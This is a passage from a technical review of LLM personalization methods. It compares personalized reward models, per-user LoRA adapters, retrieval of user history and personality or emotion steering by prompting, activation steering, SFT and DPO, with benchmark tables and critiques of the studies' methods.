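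On P-SOUPS, the pooled model did no better than guessing, as expected from the example of Ann and Ben. Dong and colleagues report a gap of up to 36% between methods, which matches the difference between learned user vectors and a plain user ID. A separate model for each user was a strong baseline. Learned vectors, which share information across users, improved on it by up to 6 points.

Sharing does not always help, though. With only 1,000 training samples on P-SOUPS, separate models reached 74% accuracy and learned vectors 55%. For the minority user in Personal-LLM, learned vectors predicted choices correctly 57% of the time, compared with 71% for a separate model and 35% for the pooled one.

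Retrieval did little better than guessing in every test. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the limited ability of a 7-billion-parameter model to learn from examples in its prompt, so the result is weak evidence about how retrieval would perform with stronger models.

They also tested new users who supplied 30, 100 or 300 pairs, but only on Personal-LLM. Group preference optimization reached 83% with 30 pairs and 85% with 100 or 300, which matched separate models trained on the full data. The pooled model stayed at 74%, and training it further on the new user's pairs lowered this to between 71% and 73%. Thirty pairs may be enough here because these users never contradict themselves and the dataset's designers can create new ones by blending the existing reward models. On the real annotators in TL;DR, group preference optimization did worse than the existing reward model even with 35,000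 training samples.

### The personalization tax

Dong and colleagues then checked whether the reward models could still recognize safe and correct answers, using a benchmark called RewardBench. They report that fitting to individuals lowered safety and reasoning scores by up to 20%, and named this loss the personalization tax. On TL;DR, where the users mostly agreed, there was almost none. Their detailed results also include the pooled model:

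| Dataset and score | Before | Separate model for each user | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS, safety | 92 | 82 | 70 |
| P-SOUPS, reasoning | 84 | 77 | 58 |
| Personal-LLM, safety | 92 | 88 | 83 |
| Personal-LLM, reasoning | 84 | 83 | 75 |
| TL;DR, safety | 92 | 93 | 87 |
| TL;DR, reasoning | 84 | 84 | 83 |

In this table, the separate models lost at most 10 points on safety and 7 on reasoning. Both losses are smaller than the headline figure, which may describe a worst case. The pooled model lost more than the separate models in every row, so "personalization tax" is a slightly misleading name. Much of the loss seems to come from further training on these datasets, and training on contradictory choices seems to do more harm than fitting one person.

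It is uncertain how far this carries over to DPO. A DPO model's log-ratios act as a reward, so pairs that teach a reward model to undervalue careful answers should also make a DPO model less likely to write them. But DPO starts from a model that already writes careful answers and limits how far training moves it from there. Lee and colleagues used DPO on the same kinds of style preference and found average losses of about 2 points on harmlessness and 4 on honesty. This is consistent with a milder effect, though the models and tests were different.

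A reward model's accuracy is also a poor guide to what a language model will write. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) used personalized reward models to guide a language model's choice of words. On summaries, the rank correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the guided models' accuracy on the same kind of choice was only 0.08 to 0.31. In another test, where the guided models wrote titles for researchers' abstracts, reward models whose accuracy differed by 20 points led to almost identical titles. Both tests used guided generation rather than DPO, but they are a reason not to treat Dong's accuracy figures as predictions of users' satisfaction.

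### Do the gains appear with real users?

Results from real people's choices are less favorable to personalization than those from simulated users. Rezk and colleagues trained seven kinds of personalized reward model on PRISM. The models' accuracy ranged from 53% to 74%, compared with 78% for an ordinary pooled model. Shenfeld's method was the most accurate of the seven.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results. It uses real users' questions, each with a pair of answers by Gemini 3 Flash, one written to satisfy the user's requirements and one to violate them. Variational preference learning and group preference optimization beat a pooled model by 6 to 10 points on lifestyle and society questions, but not on arts questions. Gemini 3 Flash scored higher than all of them, at 72% to 76%, without any information about the user, so many of the "personal"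 requirements must be things that most people would want.

A shortage of data probably explains part of the difference. Rezk's training users on PRISM had supplied about 22 preferences each, whereas Dong's largest runs used tens of thousands of samples for a handful of users. Even 22 is an unusually large number. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) started with 13,383 people who had compared models on the website Chatbot Arena, but kept only 131 after requiring at least five preference pairs per person and removing questions on which tastes would hardly differ.

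## Separate weights for each user, or retrieval of the user's history

Dong and colleagues found that a separate model for each user predicted choices well, while retrieving the user's past choices did little better than guessing. But those models only scored answers. When a language model has to produce a particular user's headline, rating or tweet, retrieval does much better than it did in that study, and the two approaches perform similarly.

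Most of the evidence comes from a benchmark called LaMP (Language Model Personalization), in which each question comes with a history of what the same user wrote or chose before. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *PROPER*, describe six of its tasks. (This Zhang is not the first author of the survey *Personalization of Large Language Models*.)

- Citations: given the title of a paper by the user and two other titles, pick the one that the user cited.
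- Movie tags: choose which of 15 tags the user gave a film, based on its description.
- Product ratings: predict the user's rating, from one to five stars, from the text of the review.
- Headlines: write the journalist's headline for a news article.
- Paper titles: write the researcher's title for an abstract.
- Tweets: turn a neutral version of a tweet back into the user's own words.

A seventh task, writing email subject lines, uses private emails that most researchers cannot access. Some studies add the task of sorting news articles into categories. All of these tasks test whether a model can predict or imitate the user, not whether the user likes the result.

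### One adapter per user

Tan, Zeng and colleagues introduced One PEFT Per User (OPPU) in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024). PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, is the family of methods that includes LoRA.

OPPU trains Llama 2 7B in two stages. The researchers first train an adapter on other people's examples so that the model learns the task, such as what the 15 movie tags mean, and merge it into the model's weights. They then freeze those weights and train a second, small adapter by SFT on one user's history. Some histories do not match the task's format. A user's tweet history, for example, has no neutral versions of the tweets, so the adapter learns to predict the next token of the user's tweets instead.

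The user's adapter can work alone or with retrieved records in the prompt. The next table compares these options for the 100 users with the longest histories. The average history ranged from 56 records for movie tags to 960 for product ratings. Higher scores are better, except for the rating error, where lower is better. "Word overlap" is the ROUGE-1 score multiplied by 100.

| Task and measure | Shared task model | Four retrieved records | User's adapter | Adapter and four records |
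|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, % correct | 65.9 | 69.1 | 68.3 | 72.3 |
| News categories, % correct | 78.7 | 83.2 | 81.0 | 83.8 |
| Movie tags, % correct | 47.8 | 62.2 | 60.0 | 64.5 |
| Ratings, average error in stars | 0.223 | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.223 |
| Headlines, word overlap | 18.6 | 19.8 | 19.1 | 19.9 |
| Paper titles, word overlap | 47.6 | 49.9 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Tweets, word overlap | 52.7 | 56.2 | 53.9 | 58.1 |

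The adapter beat the shared model on every task, but retrieving four records from the user's history beat the adapter on five of the seven. When only one record was retrieved, the adapter did better on four tasks and retrieval did better on two. Adding the adapter to four-record retrieval improved every score, though by less than one point on news categories and headlines.

Some of these differences come from tests with very few questions. On the 123 citation questions, the shared model got 81 right, the adapter 84, and retrieval 85. On the 112 rating questions, the shared model's errors totaled 25 stars and the adapter's 20. The tests on news categories, headlines and movie tags each had thousands of questions, and of these, only movie tagging shows a large benefit from personalization.

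Tan and colleagues expected adapters to help most when nothing in the history resembles the current request. To test this, they kept only the 100 records least similar to each request. Retrieving one record then did no better than the shared model on citations (62.6% against 65.9%) or paper titles (47.5 against 47.6), while the adapter still scored 68.3% and 49.3. An adapter learns from the whole history, so it depends less on finding a close match. But on tweets, retrieval stayed ahead (54.3 against 52.8), probably because almost any tweet shows how its author writes.

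### Why another comparison favored retrieval

Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, found a much larger gap on all seven LaMP tasks. Retrieval improved on the unpersonalized model by 14.92% on average, while an adapter for each user improved on it by 1.07%. Combining the two gave a 15.98% improvement, only about one percentage point more than retrieval alone.

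Two differences from OPPU probably explain most of the disagreement. Salemi and Zamani never trained on other users' data, to rule out leaks between users, so each adapter had to learn both the task and the person from one person's history. They also treated every question in the benchmark as a separate user, while OPPU tested only the most active users. Those users are unusual, since the top 10% of users supply 85% of LaMP's data, according to Zhang and colleagues.

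Salemi and Zamani found that adapters helped more when the user had more data, and they recommend retrieval for users with little. In OPPU's tests, the advantage of combining an adapter with retrieval also grew with the length of the user's history.

Salemi and Zamani found that adapters helped most with email subject lines. They suggest the model may already have seen the public reviews, papers and news articles behind the other tasks during its original training, which leaves an adapter less to add. If so, LaMP underestimates the value of adapters for private writing, which is what a real assistant would mostly handle.

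Adapters may also suit personal judgments better than personal writing. *PEFT-U* (2024) tested several methods of per-user training on Flan-T5, an older open model, using tasks on which people disagree, such as judging whether a text is hateful or funny. On average, all but one method beat ordinary zero-shot and few-shot prompting, which is a weaker baseline than retrieval.

### What an adapter costs

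A rank-8 adapter on a 4096 by 4096 matrix has 65,536 weights, as calculated earlier. Adapting two such matrices in each of a model's 32 layers takes 65,536 × 2 × 32, or about 4.2 million, weights per user. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, that is 8.4 megabytes, or 8.4 terabytes for a million users. Salemi and Zamani's adapters were larger, at 55 megabytes each, or 55 terabytes for a million users.

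LaMP users average about 48,000 tokens of history, or roughly 0.2 megabytes of text at four characters per token, so each adapter is over 40 times the size of the history it was trained on. Still, 8.4 terabytes fits on one large hard drive. It is harder to have a user's adapter in a processor's memory when that user sends a request.

Training time varies widely with the length of the history and the hardware. *Personalized Pieces* (Tan, Liu and Jiang, 2024) reports that OPPU took about 20 minutes per user on product ratings, using one RTX A6000 GPU. At that rate, a million users would take 38 years of GPU time, and the developer would have to repeat much of the training as histories grew. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 20.44 seconds per user for OPPU.

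Retrieval avoids this training but makes every prompt longer. The 2025 experiments, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, also measured the average time per request:

| Method | Milliseconds per request |
|---|---|
| No personalization | 32 |
| User's own adapter (OPPU) | 36 |
| Retrieved records | 45 |
| Written profile | 67 |
| User's full history in the prompt | 462 |

An adapter takes 20.44 seconds to train and saves about 9 milliseconds per request compared with using retrieved records, so it takes roughly 2,300 requests to recover the training time. Compared with putting the full history in the prompt, it takes only about 48. An adapter therefore suits a heavy user with a long history, provided that it does not need retraining too soon.

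### Building adapters from other people's

Several methods try to keep the benefits of a personal adapter without training a full one for each person. Per-Pcs, the method in *Personalized Pieces*, builds a new user's adapter from parts of existing ones. Tan and colleagues sorted users into 50 clusters by their histories and trained an adapter for the most active user in each cluster. A "piece" is the low-rank update at one layer of one of these adapters. Each piece has a gate, a learned vector that indicates what kind of text the piece suits.

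To assemble an adapter for a new user, Per-Pcs runs the model on the user's history. At each layer, it compares the model's activations with the gates and mixes the pieces that match best. It stores only the choice of pieces and their proportions, which takes about 38 times less space than OPPU's adapters. Per-Pcs also uses about 7 times less computation than OPPU.

Tan and colleagues report that Per-Pcs reached 99.28% of OPPU's performance on classification, but an average can hide large losses on individual tasks. On movie tags, the unpersonalized model got 34.0% right, Per-Pcs 41.0% and OPPU 46.3%, so Per-Pcs kept a little over half of OPPU's improvement. On citations, Per-Pcs did better than OPPU (59.2% against 56.0%). Compared with OPPU, it did best for users with fewer than 20 records, who gain most from other people's data.

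PROPER adds a group stage between the shared task model and each user's personal adapter. After ordinary task training, it trains several group adapters together with a router, a small component that sets how much weight each group adapter gets for each user. Users with similar tastes end up with similar weights, and nobody has to define the groups. PROPER then trains the personal adapter to learn what the earlier stages don't capture.

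On movie tags, Zhang and colleagues measured 59.3% after the shared stage, 70.1% after the group stage and 74.7% after the personal stage. Most of the improvement came before anyone had a personal adapter. On paper titles, neither later stage helped, and PROPER's word overlap of 48.8 was below OPPU's 51.9. In a separate test on the 100 least active users, PROPER scored 52.2 on titles, compared with 47.2 for OPPU. Pooling data from similar users seems to matter most when each has supplied little. It does not reduce storage, because every user still has a full adapter. Training PROPER for 100 users took 180 minutes, compared with 146 for OPPU.

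### A network that writes the adapter

Profile-to-PEFT trains a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The input is a written summary of the user's history and a few records relevant to the current request. A separate model turns this text into a vector, and the hypernetwork turns the vector into LoRA matrices for each layer. During training, Tan and colleagues attach the generated adapter to the language model, compute the SFT loss on the user's later behavior, and adjust the hypernetwork to reduce that loss.

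Adding a new user then takes 0.57 seconds of computation and no training. Training the hypernetwork took 27,167 seconds (about seven and a half hours), and the researchers estimate that the time saved makes up for this after 1,450 users.

Profile-to-PEFT averaged 58.0% accuracy on classification, compared with 56.8% for OPPU, 57.5% for the original model with the user's full history in the prompt, and 50.5% for the original model alone. Its main advantage over the full-history prompt was speed, at 40 milliseconds per request instead of 462. On users chosen to be unlike those in training, Profile-to-PEFT scored 58.1% and OPPU scored 52.8%.

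Part of this improvement has little to do with the individual. For the unfamiliar users, the average rating error was 0.465 stars with the original model and 0.258 with an adapter generated from the user's own profile. It was still only 0.276 with a random profile and 0.322 with a shuffled one. The hypernetwork seems to have learned much about how people in general rate products. In Kirk and colleagues' work with real users, most of the benefit of training similarly came from pooled choices.

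### Compact representations and the comparison of June 2026

*Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents each user with eight learned vectors, or about 32,000 numbers. Its method, TAP-PER, places these vectors before the prompt, much as P-DPO does. It also adds a second set of vectors, which it computes for each request from the user's whole history, giving more weight to relevant and recent records. The model learns to use both sets through one shared adapter.

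The eight vectors take 130 times less space than an OPPU adapter, but this comparison leaves out the vectors that TAP-PER keeps for every past record, at about 8.2 kilobytes each. These take 4.1 megabytes for a user with 500 records and 8.2 megabytes for a user with 1,000, which is almost as much as an OPPU adapter. Developers could compress or trim these vectors, but Cao and colleagues have not tested how well that works.

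They compared the main methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The columns for OPPU and Per-Pcs show the adapter without retrieval.

| Task and measure | Shared task model | Four retrieved records | OPPU | Per-Pcs | Profile-to-PEFT | TAP-PER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, % correct | 64.2 | 65.9 | 65.4 | 62.6 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
| News categories, % correct | 78.9 | 80.3 | 79.4 | 74.8 | 80.3 | 83.8 |
| Movie tags, % correct | 59.5 | 59.8 | 67.9 | 44.0 | 64.5 | 75.1 |
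| Ratings, average error in stars | 0.286 | 0.393 | 0.218 | 0.393 | 0.201 | 0.170 |
| Headlines, word overlap | 20.2 | 20.1 | 20.2 | 18.8 | 20.9 | 21.9 |
| Paper titles, word overlap | 51.2 | 51.6 | 50.2 | 45.7 | 49.5 | 53.8 |

OPPU clearly improved on the shared model only for movie tags and ratings, where the model predicts a label that depends on the user's taste. It made no difference or did slightly worse on headlines and titles, even though personal style might be expected to matter there. Combining methods did not reliably improve results. For example, adding retrieved records to OPPU cut its accuracy on movie tags from 67.9% to 54.2%.

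Per-Pcs did worse than the shared model on all six tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the original results. It improved on some tasks when Cao and colleagues added retrieval and a written profile, reaching an error of 0.188 on ratings. Researchers who reimplement a competing method may not find its best settings, so both the original and the new figures are open to some doubt.

TAP-PER ranked first in every comparison. Cao and colleagues used OPPU's split of the data, so if the citation test still has 123 questions, TAP-PER's lead over Profile-to-PEFT on that test is a single question. Its 7-point lead over OPPU on movie tags is much more convincing.

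*ProTTT* (September 2026) also found relatively small gains from training a separate LoRA adapter for each user. Its own method learns from many users how to turn a user's history into a reusable memory, which takes 2.82 seconds per user. A written profile alone made the model worse than the unpersonalized one on several tasks, so short summaries are not a safe substitute for the history. Together with Cao's results, these findings suggest that using weights to learn across many users how to represent one of them is more promising than training each person's adapter in isolation.

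### New users and changing tastes

A retrieval system can use a new record immediately after storing it, while an adapter reflects the user's history only up to the time of training. OPPU also learns from all of that history together, so old preferences can conflict with new ones, which Tan and colleagues list as a limitation.

A user's recent records can matter a good deal. TAP-PER's accuracy on movie tags fell from 75.1% to 71.4% when Cao and colleagues removed its preference for them. They also simulated new feedback arriving in five batches. Updating only the user's eight vectors steadily improved results on paper titles, where users had long histories, but helped less with movie tags, where each batch held only a few examples. Updating the shared parts as well came within about a point of retraining from scratch.

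All of these methods do little for a user with no history. TAP-PER gives new users the shared task model until their records accumulate, and Profile-to-PEFT needs at least a description of the user. Putting a stated preference in the prompt, such as "keep answers short", works from the first request.

### Privacy, correction and deletion

Supporters of personal adapters often say they are more private than retrieval, because the user's history does not have to appear in every prompt. For example, if a user's old emails mention an illness and the user asks for a draft of a note about sick leave, retrieval may add one of those emails to the prompt, which exposes its text to whatever system runs the model. With an adapter, the prompt contains only the request.

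But whoever trains the adapter reads the user's entire history. If the provider trains it, the user discloses more than retrieval would send for any one request. OPPU's argument for user ownership works best when people train on their own hardware, but phones cannot yet train such models.

A user's adapter may also expose private information. Tan and colleagues warn that someone could infer sensitive facts about the user from generated weights. *Evaluating Memorization in Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* tested three language models with an attack that tries to extract training text. Parameter-efficient methods carried less risk than standard fine-tuning, although some design choices unexpectedly increased memorization. Some risk therefore remains, and a personal adapter trains almost entirely on one person's text.

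Salemi and Zamani define a privacy violation as revealing one user's confidential information to another. By that definition, retrieval from a user's own history and an adapter trained only on that user's data are both private. Methods that learn from many users are harder to assess. Per-Pcs gives pieces of one person's adapter to other users, though it worked about as well when people shared only 20% of their pieces. Group adapters and hypernetworks contain traces of everyone in the training data.

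The approaches differ most when a user wants to see or change what the system has learned. Stored text is readable, so the user can find the email about the illness and correct or delete it, and later requests will not retrieve the original. The developer must also rewrite any summary based on it. An adapter is 4.2 million numbers that nobody can read as facts. To remove one email's influence, the developer would normally delete the email and retrain the adapter on the rest of the history, which is impossible if the provider has discarded that history to protect the user.

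Erasing everything is simpler, because the provider can delete the user's text or adapter file, along with any backups. But this doesn't remove what shared weights learned from that person. Compact representations have the same weaknesses as adapters. Cao and colleagues recommend encrypting them, limiting how long providers keep them, and giving users tools to inspect and delete them, although nobody has yet shown how a user could usefully inspect a representation made of eight vectors.

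### What consumer assistants do

The main consumer assistants have personalized their responses through text. By the end of 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could all draw on a user's earlier conversations, and ChatGPT also offered a choice of preset personalities. Their makers described these features as using saved memories, past chats and instructions, and did not advertise weights trained for each user. This approach fits the tradeoffs described above. With text, one set of weights can serve everyone, a new memory takes effect at once, and users can read and delete their saved memories.

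Phones may be a better place for personal weights, because a phone usually has one user and its small model has more to gain. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) notes that Android's system for running models on the phone already supports LoRA adapters. But training an adapter on the phone is impractical, because training needs far more memory than running the model. A high-end phone has 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory for everything it does, and the weights of one typical model take 3.2 gigabytes even after compression to 4 bits each.

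Their solution is a hypernetwork that runs entirely on the phone and produces an adapter from examples of the user's writing. It uses the phone's language model to process the examples, so it adds few weights, and the phone can delete the added weights once the adapter exists. The researchers, most of them at Google, report that this method performed as well as or better than training an adapter or putting examples in the prompt.

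Augenstein and colleagues propose using adapters alongside retrieval. The adapter would capture lasting habits, such as writing to friends in dialect and to colleagues in formal English, leaving the prompt free for details that matter once, such as the time and place of a party. They trained their hypernetwork on a server to generate adapters that reproduced the predictions of a teacher model with the user's examples in its prompt.

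## The same traits by prompting, activation steering and training

Personal adapters work best for users with long histories. A personality questionnaire requires much less from a user, since 120 items take 10 to 20 minutes to answer. *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yang and Zhang, 2024) used such answers to fit models to individual people, and compared activation steering, prompting and DPO.

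Their dataset, Personality Alignment with Personality Inventories (PAPI), contains the answers of 307,313 volunteers to two Big Five questionnaires, one with 120 items and one with 300. A model learns from a person's answers to the shorter questionnaire and then predicts their answers to the longer one. The researchers sorted the volunteers into 300 clusters and tested each method on the most typical person in each cluster.

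The score for a trait is the average distance between the model's answers and the person's on a five-point scale. The composite score is the sum of the five trait scores, so a composite of 5 means the model was off by one point per item on average.

### Steering a few attention heads for each person

Zhu and colleagues' own method, Personality Activation Search (PAS), shifts the output of some attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information between tokens. It leaves the model's weights unchanged.

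1. PAS presents the person's questionnaire statements to the model, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and records the output of every head.
2. For each head, it trains a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell the two answers apart from that head's output alone. It keeps the heads with the most accurate probes. Of the numbers tested, 24 heads worked best.
3. The weights of each probe give the direction in which to shift that head.
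4. PAS searches for the strength of shift, between 0 and 10, that brings the model's answers closest to the person's.

With these shifts in place, layer $l$ computes

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h} Q_l^h\bigl(\text{Att}_l^h(P_l^h x_l) + \alpha\,\sigma_l^h\bigr)$$

Here $x_l$ stands for the activations entering the layer, $P_l^h$ converts them into the smaller space of head $h$, $\text{Att}_l^h$ is the head's normal computation, and $Q_l^h$ converts the result back. The shift $\sigma_l^h$ is zero for heads that PAS did not select, and $\alpha$ is its strength. By the researchers' count, one person's shifts take about 1,000 numbers, compared with about 4.2 million weights for a small personal adapter.

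The table gives the composite scores, where lower is better.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAS | 4.41 | 4.74 | – |
| Person's answers in the prompt | 5.96 | 5.21 | 4.42 |
| Written description of the person in the prompt | 7.03 | 7.12 | 7.71 |
| DPO | 7.45 | 7.21 | – |

PAS on the 8B model was off by 0.88 points per item, the same as GPT-4o with the person's answers in its prompt. DPO was off by 1.49. If people's answers were spread evenly over the five options, random guessing would be off by 1.6 and always choosing the middle option would be off by 1.2. Real answers are less evenly spread, but the comparison suggests DPO had learned very little about the person.

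The 300-item questionnaire includes the 120 items used for training. Unless the researchers removed them, as they did for a test of free writing, up to 40% of the test items had already appeared in training. This overlap would affect every method, though not necessarily equally.

### Is PAS better than DPO in a fifth of the time?

Zhu and colleagues say in their abstract that PAS outperforms DPO in a fifth of the time. Elsewhere they say a sixth, once compared with both DPO and PPO (a reinforcement learning method) and twice compared with PPO alone. In each case they are comparing PAS with training that barely worked, and their DPO setup probably explains much of DPO's failure.

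For each item, the chosen response was the person's answer, such as "Very Accurate", and the rejected response was its opposite, "Very Inaccurate". These pairs teach the model which side of the scale to choose, but not whether to choose "very" or "moderately", which the test also measures. The training data also excluded all neutral answers because they have no opposite.

The training was long for so little data. It ran for 250 updates of 16 pairs each, or 4,000 pairs in total, so it used each of the 120 items at least 33 times. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 0.0005. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to train emotions into the similar Llama 3.1 8B. At the same learning rate, the coherence of that model's writing fell to 1.0 on a scale from 1 to 5 after 256 updates, compared with 2.5 at a fifth of the rate.

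Other kinds of fine-tuning came much closer to PAS than DPO did. In an additional experiment on the 8B model, Zhu and colleagues report composite scores of 4.89 for full fine-tuning, 4.94 for LoRA and 5.04 for a memory-saving version of LoRA. PAS was ahead by only 0.1 points per item, and all three methods beat it on neuroticism, though it was faster and used less memory. The evidence supports a slight advantage for PAS over fine-tuning in predicting questionnaire answers, but not the large advantage suggested by the comparison with DPO.

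A model that predicts a person's answers well also won't necessarily give responses they prefer. Five graduate students completed the questionnaire and then compared models' answers to 300 general questions. They preferred the model that PAS had fitted to them in 38% of comparisons and the original Llama 3 70B in 31%, and called the other 31% ties. Zhu and colleagues conclude that an assistant that shares the user's values is "certainly" a good one, but the fitted model's lead over the original was small. Its lead was clearer over a model fitted to the opposite of each student's answers.

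### Prompts gave the strongest emotions

Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared more methods in PsySET, a benchmark for emotions and personality traits. They tested prompting, activation steering, SFT and DPO on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B.

For emotions such as anger, joy and guilt, they had the models describe their feelings, invent memories, and continue ambiguous situations, such as a late-night text from an unknown number. A GPT-4o model then named the emotion in each answer. The models also chose their current emotion from a list. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, with fluency and coherence on a scale from 1 to 5.

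| Method | Target emotion in open answers | Target emotion chosen from list | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with instructions only | 77.5% | 100% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Few-shot prompt | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Steering, two middle layers | 74.6% | 98.6% | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Steering, all layers, high strength | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| SFT | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| DPO | 57.8% | 34.0% | 4.5 | 3.8 |

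The few-shot prompt told the model to pretend to be a human with the emotion and listed five statements that express it, such as "You feel like yelling." On the other three models, it produced the target emotion in 89.5% to 93.9% of open answers, compared with 62.3% to 84.6% for the best SFT results and 49.4% to 60.6% for the best DPO results. Five of the researchers compared pairs of answers and also found the few-shot prompt strongest, followed by steering in the middle layers.

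The table shows the best setting for each method, so it does not compare SFT and DPO fairly. The SFT model trained for 2,048 steps on neutral sentences rewritten in an emotional tone, while the DPO model trained for 128 steps on social media posts labeled by emotion. In a further experiment, both methods used the same posts, and DPO did better, reaching 49.4% after 256 steps while SFT reached 33.7% after 1,024.

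The choice of data mattered more than the choice of method. SFT on a collection of emotional self-descriptions reached only 5.5%, although the few-shot prompts took their five statements from the same collection. Training on such statements may teach the model their format instead of the emotion, whereas a prompt can use them directly.

### How well each method controls intensity

A tutor might need to sound slightly frustrated but not furious. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tried to vary the intensity of an emotion by adding words such as "very little" or "very intense" to the prompt. They conclude that prompts give only limited control over intensity, because even the mildest few-shot prompt produced a recognizable emotion in 76.6% of answers, compared with 86.9% for the strongest.

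But this depends on the wording. With a template prompting the model to simulate someone's language and tone, the figure rose from 24.4% at the lowest setting to 66.0% at the next and 86.1% at the highest. These percentages show how often the emotion was recognizable, so they only roughly measure its intensity.

Steering gave the smoothest control, since expression rose steadily with steering strength. SFT gave fairly smooth control through the number of training steps and kept the text fluent, but a developer would have to save a separate adapter for each level. DPO was unpredictable. On Gemma, for example, 60.6% of answers expressed the target emotion after 2,048 steps but only 37.8% after 4,096.

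### Personality scores depended on the test

PsySET measures the Big Five with a questionnaire, an open-answer version of the TRAIT test, and essays. On TRAIT, the model writes one sentence about what it would do in a situation, and a GPT model rates the trait from 1 to 5. A classifier scores the essays, but it was right only 60.8% of the time on essays by real students, so its scores are the weakest evidence of the three. PsySET reports most of the results in charts without exact numbers.

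Few-shot prompts produced a larger difference between introverted and extraverted versions of a model than other kinds of prompt did. But nearly every answer from the extraverted version scored 5 on TRAIT, so the prompt created a caricature with little variety. Steering in the middle layers matched or exceeded the best prompt on TRAIT and the essays. SFT and DPO did well on the questionnaire but worse on the other two tests.

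When the researchers varied the requested extraversion from very low to very high, prompts, steering and SFT all moved the scores in the right direction. SFT covered a narrower range on TRAIT but produced the most extreme scores on the questionnaire. The questionnaire result is uncertain, because in the same appendix they also describe SFT as weak on extraversion in the questionnaire.

The training data probably explain SFT's pattern. Each example consisted of a question about whether the model agreed with a statement, such as "I hate new ideas and artistic things," and a one-word answer, "Yes" or "No". This trains the model to answer questionnaires but gives it no examples of how an open or extraverted person writes or acts.

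Some traits were also harder to change than others. Even with strong prompts, it was hard to make models neurotic or change their agreeableness on TRAIT. Banayeeanzade and colleagues suggest that developers had already trained the models to be calm and agreeable, which leaves little room to raise agreeableness and makes neuroticism harder to induce.

### Why training did better in other experiments

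These results seem to conflict with BIG5-CHAT, where training did at least slightly better than prompting, and with *Open Character Training*, where it did much better. But the experiments trained models differently. BIG5-CHAT used 20,000 dialogues per trait, and *Open Character Training* used about 14 million tokens of in-character text. PsySET's personality data had one-word responses, and its best DPO run on emotions lasted 128 steps.

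Another difference is that BIG5-CHAT gave its trained models a prompt that named the trait. PsySET removed such instructions from the training data, so its adapters had to produce the trait without them.

PsySET also measures how strongly a trait shows when a developer asks for it, not whether the trait persists when a user tries to remove it. A prompt can produce the strongest expression of a trait and still lose its effect as soon as a user tells the model to stop acting, as prompted personas often did in *Open Character Training*. Being easy to switch off is an advantage for a passing emotion, but a company that wants its assistant to keep the same character with every user would care more about persistence.

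### Combining several traits

A developer can request several traits in one prompt, though Rajput's models hardly followed five labels at once. A developer can also train a model on mixed data for several traits, as Chen and colleagues did for whole Myers–Briggs types. But each new profile requires another training run, and five traits make 32 profiles even with only high and low levels.

It would take less compute to train one adapter per trait and add them together, so that a layer computes with $W_0 + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$. But their effects on the traits may not add, because each adapter was trained without the other. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) cites 2025 work by Sun and colleagues, who merged fine-tuned personality traits and found that control weakened when they combined all five.

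Steering directions can interfere too. Suppose the directions for extraversion and openness have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). Adding both at strength 4 moves the activations by 4 + 2 = 6 along each direction. Adding extraversion and subtracting openness at the same strength moves them by only 4 − 2 = 2. The effect of steering extraversion at strength 4 therefore depends on the strength used for openness.

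Bhandari and colleagues found that the five trait directions overlap considerably. In four models, three dimensions accounted for 93% to 96% of the variation among them. For unrelated directions of equal length, the figure would be 60%, or 75% if the calculation first subtracts their average. The researchers argue that this shared structure lets traits be combined reliably, but their main experiments steered one trait at a time.

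In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) tried to make the directions independent. They trained a probe for one trait on the model's activations as it processed BIG5-CHAT text, and used the probe's weights as the steering direction. They then trained a probe for the next trait on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations steered by the first probe at random strengths, so that its direction would separate high from low levels of its trait regardless of the first probe's steering. They trained each later probe in the same way, using steering from all the earlier ones. The resulting directions overlapped much less.

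The method was tested on Llama 3 8B with one profile: high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness. The model answered the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory with short sentences about itself, and GPT-4 scored the sentences from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and usually rises as the text becomes less coherent.

| Method | Extraversion (target: high) | Neuroticism (target: high) | Agreeableness (target: low) | Perplexity |
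|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Directions trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Directions trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

Training the directions in sequence worked better than training them separately, which barely moved the traits and nearly tripled perplexity. But even sequential training raised perplexity by 46%, close to the 50% that Hoppe and colleagues treat as a failure. They also acknowledge that steering more traits at once requires a weaker shift in each to keep the text coherent. Since each direction depends on the earlier ones, replacing an early one would probably mean retraining those that follow.

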